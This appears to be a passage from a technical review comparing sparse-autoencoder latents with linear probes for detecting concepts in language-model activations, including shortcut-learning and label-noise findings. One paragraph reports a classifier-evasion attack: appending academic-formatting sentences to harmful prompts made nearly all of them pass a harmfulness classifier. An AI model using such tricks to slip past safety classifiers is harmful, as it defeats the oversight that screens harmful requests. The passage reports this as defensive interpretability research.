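The word-count baseline also makes the latents look less impressive. Its average is almost the same as that of the latents picked with labels, even though it doesn't use the network's activations. For many of these concepts, the words in the text are probably enough to detect the concept.

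The way the texts were produced may help every method that uses labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts, but the ordinary negatives came from the Gemma model under study, so a detector chosen or trained on these labels can score higher by recognising which model wrote a text. A latent chosen by its description does not have this advantage. The difficult negatives in the test set, which use a related word in another sense, limit the advantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. Using one concept's positive texts as negatives for another would measure how much of the advantage remains.

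Wu and colleagues also computed F1, first with equal numbers of positives and negatives and then with 3,600 more negatives, which lowered the prevalence to about 1%. The second setting is much harder, because a false positive rate of 1% produces about as many false alarms as there are positives. The methods' ranking hardly changed, and the latents chosen by description did poorly in both settings, even though a rarely active unit might be expected to raise few false alarms. They chose each threshold to maximise F1 and don't mention using separate data to do so, so all the F1 scores are probably somewhat too high.

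### Regions instead of directions

A latent measures activations along one direction, but a unit can also measure closeness to a typical activation. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds such units by sorting activations into groups. The method subtracts a common average from each activation vector and scales the result to length 1. Each vector then joins the group whose first member is nearest, or starts a new group if no first member is close enough. A text's score for a group is the highest cosine similarity between any token in the text and the group's mean.

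On the AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Rumbelow picked one group per concept by AUROC on the 144 training texts, as Wu and colleagues had done with autoencoder latents. The average test AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the latents and 0.946 for the probe. Sorting the activations took about a thousandth as many tokens as training the autoencoder.

Rumbelow scored ten configurations on the test set, and 0.937 is the best result. Each score is an average over 500 concepts, so luck should inflate the best of ten very little, but the choice of configuration matters. Four of the five group sizes beat the latents when the group's mean was used to represent it, with scores from 0.915 to 0.937. Using the group's first member instead, only one size beat them, at 0.914, and the lowest score was 0.832.

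The advantage may arise because cosine similarity ranks every text, while a latent is zero on every text where it is inactive and so cannot rank those texts against each other. Scoring the latents by their values before the activation function would test this. The advantage may also be specific to this benchmark. On other tasks, which covered professions, sentiment and news topics, a classifier limited to one group reached 98% of the accuracy of a classifier limited to one entry of the raw activation vector.

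The coarsest version has only 226 groups for 500 concepts, so more than half of the concepts must share a group with another concept, yet the average AUROC was still 0.889. A detector can therefore score well on AxBench without being specific to its concept, perhaps because most negatives also differ from the positives in topic or style.

### What high-scoring latents responded to

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent for each of their datasets and asked a language model to describe it. Their autoencoder had about 131,000 latents, and they searched the 128 whose average activations differed most between the classes.

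| Task | What the latent responded to | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | Living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
| Fake news | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Basketball players among athletes | Basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
| Spam text messages | Words about text messaging | 0.907 |
| Male historical figures | References to women | 0.892 |
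| Text by ChatGPT, not by a person | Punctuation, mainly full stops | 0.816 |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |

Some of these latents detect the concept well, including the one for women once its sign is reversed. Others exploit a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, so a latent for punctuation could tell them apart. Another latent had AUROCs of about 0.99 for three different topics in one news dataset, so it was very unlikely to be recognising their content. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it tracked the length of the text. A trained probe can learn the same shortcuts, so its higher AUROC wouldn't reveal them.

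The "living room" latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Even the 0.64 may have little to do with living rooms, because a latent described as responding to scientific equipment scored 0.65 on the same French sentences. Across eight datasets in which the language, names or difficulty had changed, logistic regression on the raw activations usually performed better than a probe on latents.

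Bricken and colleagues found the opposite with translated prompts. Their classifier could combine many latents from an autoencoder trained on a lot of biology, so it may have had latents for pathogens that work in several languages. "Living room" is a fixed English phrase, and a latent for it may not respond to *salon*. Whether a latent works in a second language probably depends on the concept and has to be tested in that language.

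A latent for bad grammar had an AUROC of only 0.76 on a standard dataset of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. When Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that activated the latent but were labelled grammatical, they found that many were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. If 25% of the labels were wrong at random and the classes were balanced, even a perfect on-off detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75.

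On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent, which never trained on the bad labels, agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. But this test favours any classifier that departs from the dataset's labels, since a classifier that matched them perfectly would be wrong on all of these sentences and even random guessing would be right on half. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Logistic regression also exposed the mislabelled sentences, although Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this only after they had found the problem through the latent.

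### A latent for the word "keys"

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) searched for latents that predict a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 of them. Of the 24,576 latents at one layer, the one whose average activation differed most between failures and successes had the public description "cryptographic keys".

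This latent was active on 42 of the 61 failures and on 3 of the 239 successes. It detects failure with a precision of 93%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.34 for always predicting failure. The on-off formula gives an AUROC of 0.84, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 0.839, so the strength of the activation added almost nothing to the AUROC.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
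| Best latent | 0.839 |
| 10 best latents | 0.837 |
| 100 best latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The last three scores are too close to rank, since they varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between parts of the data, but the single latent clearly scored lower. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used one fixed ranking of the latents for every round of the cross-validation. If they based that ranking on all 300 sentences, the test sentences helped to pick the latents, which would make the scores for 10 and 100 latents slightly too high.

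The latent succeeds because the word "keys" predicts most of the model's failures in these sentences. The object was "the keys" in 45 sentences, and the model failed on 42 of them. Searching for the word "keys" would therefore make almost the same predictions as the latent, without reading the network. The nine next-best latents added nothing, probably because they carry the same information.

Two further checks weakened the claim that this latent explains the failures. Removing its contribution from the activations did not improve accuracy on the 45 sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of sentences from different random seeds, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" sentences in each set, but this latent ranked first in only one. When several units carry nearly the same information, small changes in the data determine which one ranks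 first, so a report should also list the units ranked just below it.

### When a less accurate unit is still worth using

Training a probe requires a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled, a limitation Wu and colleagues acknowledge for the supervised methods in their benchmark. An autoencoder learns its latents without anyone choosing the concepts first, so they are useful for finding problems that nobody had labelled.

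Bricken and colleagues examined the latents that most influenced their classifier and found one that counted as evidence of harmlessness but responded to instructions for formatting academic papers. The harmless prompts in the training data had often included such instructions. The researchers then added each of three such sentences to 300 harmful prompts, and nearly all of the 900 altered prompts passed as harmless. The attack also worked on the raw-activation classifier, although nobody had found the weakness by inspecting that classifier. A similar search using the raw activations with the largest weights produced phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which changed few decisions.

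Researchers can also inspect a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for ChatGPT's writing over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it, too, responded mostly to punctuation. But a probe produces a single list of examples that mixes together all the reasons for its scores, while individual latents can show several of those reasons separately. Public databases already hold examples and descriptions for many latents, which saves work, though the descriptions need checking.

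A shortage of labels is only sometimes a reason to use a single unit instead of a linear probe. The 144 training texts for one AxBench concept cost less than a cent to generate, so labels are easy to get for concepts that a language model can write about. Labels are still scarce for rare events that are hard to imitate, and a unit can help in those cases if something other than the labels narrows the search. With ten positives and ten negatives, the best of 16,000 useless units reaches an AUROC of about 0.96 by chance, but the best of 20 reaches only about 0.75. A researcher might therefore use descriptions of the units to pick 20 candidates, and use the labels only to choose among them.

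Anyone who relies on a particular latent should also keep the autoencoder it came from. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different latents, so a latent from one ordinary autoencoder may have no close match in another. They propose a training method that makes the results more consistent.

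For a detector that has to catch as many cases as possible, these advantages rarely make up for lower recall at the same false positive rate. The researcher can instead use the probe as the detector and read the examples on which the probe and the unit disagree. Some will be cases the unit missed, but others may result from wrong labels or from shortcuts the probe has learned.
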